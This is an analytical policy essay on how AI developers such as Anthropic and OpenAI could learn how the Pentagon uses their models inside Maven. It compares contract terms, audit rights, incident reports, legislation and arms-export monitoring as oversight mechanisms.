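"Developer oversight" can mean the power to limit how a model is used or the ability to learn how it is used, and the Pentagon objects mainly to the first. A contract can forbid a use without giving the developer a way to detect it, so Anthropic could win its rehearing, return to Maven on its old terms and still not know how the military was using Claude. A developer could also receive detailed reports but have no power to object to the uses they describe.

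### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's argument is about accountability. Voters choose the president and Congress, but they can't vote out the head of an AI company. Congress can also investigate the military or cut its funding, and an officer who gives an unlawful order can face a court martial. In April 2026 the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. AFPI adds that a supplier able to withhold or condition a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

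Integrators strengthen this argument. Maven's users now have models from several developers, and if each developer set its own limits, the rules for a task could change whenever a builder switched models. It can also be unclear what a limit covers. If a drone picks between two targets that a commander has already approved, someone has to decide whether it counts as fully autonomous, and the Pentagon wants its own lawyers to make that decision.

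However, officials are accountable only for what voters and Congress can find out, which may be very little when the AI's part in an operation is secret.

Anthropic has a different argument for each of its two limits. Its argument for the limit on lethal autonomous warfare is about engineering. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Dario Amodei told the Pentagon in January 2026 that the company's proposals came from knowing its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A developer can set such a limit without claiming authority over military decisions, just as an aircraft maker can set a maximum safe speed. Amodei also wrote that fully autonomous weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research to make the models more reliable. So this limit could disappear as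 the models improve.

At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Anthropic's technology "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They meant this as a reason to let the Pentagon avoid a supplier it distrusts. It also supports Anthropic's position, since it is at least as good a reason to keep such a model out of the decision to fire. But Anthropic's knowledge is also limited, because the company doesn't see the data and tools that Palantir connects to the model.

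The surveillance limit depends more on values. Amodei pointed out that the US government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. This is a good argument for changing the law but a weaker one for letting a developer set the rule, because knowing what a model can do with the records doesn't make a company an authority on how much privacy people should have. A company can still decline to sell its product for a purpose it thinks is wrong.

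Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks the companies' policies and assurances are inadequate safeguards. She told Biddle that private corporations were gaining power over "ultimately state obligations", such as recommending targets or deciding which guardrails constrain a military. In 2025 the Pentagon contracted with all four leading developers to forecast the risks of their own future products. Khlaaf told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessments would serve the public better.

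A law or an independent auditor could cover every model the military uses, whichever company supplied it, so oversight would not depend on Palantir passing on a developer's policy. But laws take a long time to write, and auditors need the military to give them access.

Another concern is how companies will respond if the government punishes them for setting limits. *The Cost of Conscience* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, February 2026) warned that the industry would learn that "responsibility is a liability". Trade associations predicted in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that technology companies would reconsider whether government work was worth the risk. So far the leading developers have not left, and OpenAI, Google and xAI all agreed to supply the classified networks. Companies are therefore more likely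 to stay and ask for fewer limits than to leave.

### Flow-down rules and audit rights

Anthropic already required its partners to accept its two bans. A mandatory flow-down rule would go further by making every prime contractor write such limits into its contract with the Pentagon. This would bind the military and stop a commander who follows the contract from using the model in a forbidden way, but the developer wouldn't learn of a breach through the rule.

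The rule would impose little burden, but the Pentagon is pursuing the opposite policy. Defense Secretary Hegseth has ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into AI contracts, so Congress would probably have to impose mandatory flow-down over the department's objections. The General Services Administration's AI clause shows that the government can push terms through a whole supply chain, though it has used that power for its own requirements rather than for developers' limits.

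Audit rights would let a developer see much more. Software companies often reserve the right to inspect a customer's records, usually to check that the customer has paid for enough licences. A developer could ask Palantir for a similar right to inspect prompts and the actions that followed them. An auditor could then use Palantir's traces to follow a model's answer through to the order it contributed to.

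But Palantir can't share records from a classified network without the Pentagon's permission. An auditor would need a clearance, and nobody may have kept the logs. Palantir also promises customers that outside model suppliers can't see their prompts, and many customers value that promise. A narrower audit right might be easier to get. A cleared auditor could check a sample of the logs against the usage policy and tell the developer only whether there had been a breach.

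### Usage summaries and incident reports

A developer could learn something about how its model is used without seeing any prompts. Amazon has at times given model developers anonymised totals from its abuse-detection software. A military version might report how many requests each type of application made in a quarter and how many got high risk scores. Claude Gov already records such scores, so the software would need few changes, but the Pentagon would have to let the totals leave the network.

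Because the timing of a rise in traffic can reveal an operation, officials might delay the reports and round the numbers, but each precaution would make the reports less useful to the developer. The totals would also miss misuse that looks like ordinary use, so they are better for showing that many planners have adopted a model than for detecting a breach.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If several units reported that a model was treating old map labels as current, the department could warn the others before anyone was hurt. If officials also passed the reports to the developer, it could correct the problem in the model's next version.

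The strike on the girls' school in Minab shows why a developer might need incident reports. Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike, and he said he didn't know, according to The Intercept. He could have learned the answer from an incident report after an investigation. But someone has to suspect that the model contributed before a report is filed, and a unit that fears blame may be slow to report a near miss. Incident reports also wouldn't cover an operation in which the model worked perfectly.

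### OpenAI's 2026 agreement

OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon is the most ambitious public attempt to keep a developer involved after delivery. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February, the day after the agreement, OpenAI claimed that the deal had more guardrails than any earlier classified AI agreement, "including Anthropic's".

The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI also announced three limits, which are broader than the contract language it published:

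| Limit OpenAI announced | Published contract wording | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No directing autonomous weapons | The system won't independently direct such weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Weapons for which none of these requires human control |
| No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional use for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws | Information about Americans that the system collects unintentionally |
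| No high-stakes automated decisions | The system won't take over decisions for which the same authorities require human approval | Decisions that those authorities let software make |

The gap is widest for weapons. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the Arms Control Association points out that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. OpenAI said the Pentagon couldn't loosen the contract's limits by changing its policy, because the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing. But in the excerpts OpenAI published, only the weapons directive is cited with a date.

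The surveillance wording improved within days. OpenAI's first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March it announced new language covering deliberate tracking, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers, the practice Amodei had complained about. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

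Besides the wording, OpenAI relies on its promise to deploy only in the cloud, behind safeguards it runs itself, including classifiers it can update. It would also place cleared engineers with the government and keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop". OpenAI said this would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its limits, and that it could terminate the contract after a breach. As described, these arrangements would give OpenAI much more oversight than Anthropic had with Claude Gov, whose monitor can't block anything and reports nothing to the company.

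Some of this has support beyond OpenAI's announcement. A contract amendment of 27 February, obtained by The Intercept, allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. It also contains a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The heading shows the two sides agreed on something about oversight, but it could refer to OpenAI overseeing the military's use or the Pentagon overseeing OpenAI's system. The released Google and xAI documents have no such section, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks.

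Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a message to his staff, according to a news report that the District Court described. He wrote it within hours of the deal, as a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon's business. Biddle made a more specific criticism, that the agreement ultimately allows any use the government considers legal. This is a fair reading of the weapons clause, but it leaves out the safeguards. A filter that OpenAI controls could in principle block a lawful request.

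OpenAI may not be willing to use its filters that way. It says it has "full discretion" over its safeguards, but it has also agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, and the published terms don't specify which takes precedence when the two conflict. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the supply-chain law, a supplier can count as a risk for refusing to allow a use. So OpenAI has a strong reason to block only what the Pentagon already agrees is forbidden.

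The dispute over refusals adds to the doubt. One contract document that Biddle obtained described "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was a draft and that it had rejected the phrase. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed the document as the signed version but withdrew the confirmation hours later, and a Pentagon spokesperson said no active contract with OpenAI contained those words. The 27 February amendment has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government redacted the text below it.

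The Pentagon clearly wanted a model that rarely refuses, but it's uncertain how far OpenAI went to meet that request. OpenAI's promise not to supply "guardrails off" models doesn't settle the question, since a model could keep some safeguards and still refuse much less often than the commercial version.

### Do OpenAI's terms hold inside Maven?

OpenAI's announcement didn't mention Maven or Palantir, yet Maven's users have since adopted ChatGPT. Whether the February terms cover that use depends partly on how Maven got the model. If the Pentagon obtained it under its direct agreement and had Palantir connect it, OpenAI can hold the Pentagon to those terms. But if Palantir rented the model through Microsoft or Amazon, the cloud provider's terms may apply instead. OpenAI and the Pentagon haven't published enough to show which happened.

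Even if the terms apply, OpenAI's classifiers would cover only part of the work. Suppose a function in Maven uses the model to rank enemy depots by how hard they would be to replace. A classifier could analyze the request and the ranking. But to tell whether an autonomous weapon was involved, OpenAI would also need to know whether a person reviewed the ranking before other software acted on it. That information is in Palantir's records, so OpenAI can't independently verify compliance with its weapons limit without access to them.

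Restricting the model to the cloud does less to prevent fully autonomous weapons than OpenAI claimed. The company argued that such a weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. This is true of a drone that has to choose its own targets after losing its radio link. But a model in a data centre could choose the targets and assign them to drones that use simpler software to steer. OpenAI's other limits might still forbid this.

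The rule about intelligence agencies would be easier to apply. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency is part of the Defense Department and has long worked on Maven. Under the March terms, its analysts would apparently need a separate agreement before using OpenAI's model in Maven. Palantir's software already lets administrators restrict a model to particular organisations, but OpenAI would still have to trust someone else to choose the right setting, or send an engineer to check it.

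Those engineers may be OpenAI's best source of information inside Maven, because they can learn what a tool is for, which no classifier can reliably infer from a prompt. But Maven has more than 100,000 users, and a few engineers can't watch them all. They also can't share classified details with uncleared colleagues, who may include the people deciding whether to renew the contract. And their job is to help the customer, who may exclude an engineer from meetings for repeatedly asking awkward questions.

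### Independent auditors

An auditor who worked for neither the developer nor the military could examine the whole system, including the parts that Palantir and the cloud provider control. The auditor could be the Pentagon's inspector general, a private company with cleared staff, or the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. It could read the classified logs and publish a short finding on whether a unit had followed the rules.

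Each possible auditor would have a weakness. The inspector general works inside the department, and the president can remove him. The GAO answers to Congress but depends on the department for access to records. A private auditor would probably want more work from the Pentagon, the same problem as with Scale AI's testing. People with security clearances who understand language models are also scarce and expensive.

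An audit is the best way to check how people use a model, because the auditor can compare the prompts with what happened afterwards. But it may not help the developer, since an inspector general might find a serious breach, report it to Congress in a classified annex and never tell the model's developer. This may be fine if the purpose is to protect the public, because Congress can act on the finding. A developer that wants to fix its model would need the auditor to share the relevant part of the finding.

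### Laws limiting use

The Senate committee's draft is the most developed legislative proposal. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require systems to let human operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control. Systems would also have to keep records of the data and logic used to select targets. The draft bans AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it doesn't include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons.

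Most of the language came from a bill by senior Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft also includes large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's aim as keeping humans in authority over lethal force.

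The record-keeping rule could matter most for intermediaries such as Palantir, which would have to build systems that preserve the reasons for choosing a target, even if the model's developer never asked it to. An investigator could then see whether a language model had suggested a building as a target and which records it had used.

But the draft wouldn't replace Anthropic's two limits. It largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, as long as commanders can exercise ultimate responsibility. On domestic surveillance, it is less specific than other Democratic senators' proposals. The draft also gives an important job to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

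Outside groups want stronger safeguards. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) argues that important gaps remain in the protection of civilians. In October, the Center for American Progress urged lawmakers in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* to include robust guardrails in the final bill. The provisions the committee approved will become law only if the House and Senate agree on a single text and the president signs it or Congress overrides his veto.

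NYU Stern's Center for Business and Human Rights expects other governments to write the rules if the US doesn't, and mentions the European Union's AI Act. The act would be little help here, since it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### A precedent in arms exports

The US government already monitors what happens to the weapons it sends abroad. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the Pentagon runs a programme called Golden Sentry for government-to-government transfers, and the State Department runs Blue Lantern for companies' direct sales. Buyers agree to conditions on use and resale. For sensitive items such as Stinger missiles, American staff visit storage sites and check serial numbers against an inventory.

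Golden Sentry, the Pentagon's program for monitoring military equipment transferred to other countries, has a mixed record. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion in closely monitored equipment sent to Ukraine. Few inspectors could travel around the war zone, so the overdue inventories didn't show that equipment had been stolen. A 2022 GAO report on Central America identified a more basic problem. The Pentagon had not evaluated whether the program could provide reasonable assurance that recipients were using equipment only for its intended purpose.

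Counting missiles is easier than finding out how someone used them, and the same is true of AI models. An inspector could confirm that a classified network holds one approved copy of Claude without learning anything about the millions of questions people had asked it. But software, unlike a Stinger missile, can record each use automatically.

The bigger difference is that developers have less leverage over the Pentagon than the US has over foreign arms buyers. Those buyers accept American inspectors because they want more American weapons and the US can refuse the next shipment. When Anthropic tried to keep two conditions on its product, the Pentagon replaced the product and tried to shut the company out of the defence market. A developer could hardly send its own inspectors to a combatant command, so any monitoring scheme would need the Pentagon's consent or an order from Congress.

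### The Maduro raid as a test

The proposals look quite different when applied to a case like the reported use of Claude in the Maduro raid. The table shows whether the developer would have learned of the use under each proposal, assuming that the military used a model through Palantir on a classified network, that the model worked, and that nobody broke the usage policy.

| Proposal | Would the developer have known? | When? |
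|---|---|---|
| Mandatory flow-down | No | Never |
| Audit rights | Yes, if the audit covered that night's logs | Weeks or months afterwards |
| Usage summaries | It might have guessed from a rise in traffic | At the next report |
| Incident reports | No, because nothing went wrong | Never |
| Cleared staff on site | A few employees might have | Possibly during planning, more likely soon afterwards |
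| Developer-run safeguards in the cloud | Possibly, if an alert reached cleared staff | Within hours or days |
| Independent auditors | Only if they shared their findings | Probably months afterwards |
| The Senate committee's rules | No, unless officials shared the records | Unclear |
| Monitoring like that for arms exports | Probably only that the military still had its copy | At the next inspection |

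The developer could not have relied on any of these measures to learn of the raid in advance. It probably should not have had advance notice, because each extra person who knows about a secret operation makes a leak more likely, and a leak could have killed people on both sides. A rule requiring such notice would also come close to giving the developer the approval role that the Pentagon accused Anthropic of wanting.

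The case for telling the developer about an operation afterwards is much stronger. The developer of a closed model is often the only company that can correct a fault in the model's training, and it can't correct faults it never hears about. It also can't honestly assure the public that customers follow its policy if it has no way to check. Neither reason requires giving the developer a say over the next operation.

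On-site staff would probably have been the fastest source of information, and an audit the most reliable. But the raid became a problem for Anthropic because someone from the company apparently raised it with Palantir, and the Pentagon took this as a sign of disloyalty. A cleared engineer who raised a similar operation could also be seen as disloyal.

A contract could prevent some of this by giving the developer an explicit right to ask, after an operation, whether the use of its model complied with the contract. A named official would have to answer yes or no within a set time, without describing the operation. Anthropic would have had an answer within weeks, and Palantir would have had no reason to treat the question as a warning. The developer would still have to trust the official, and could ask only about operations it had heard of.
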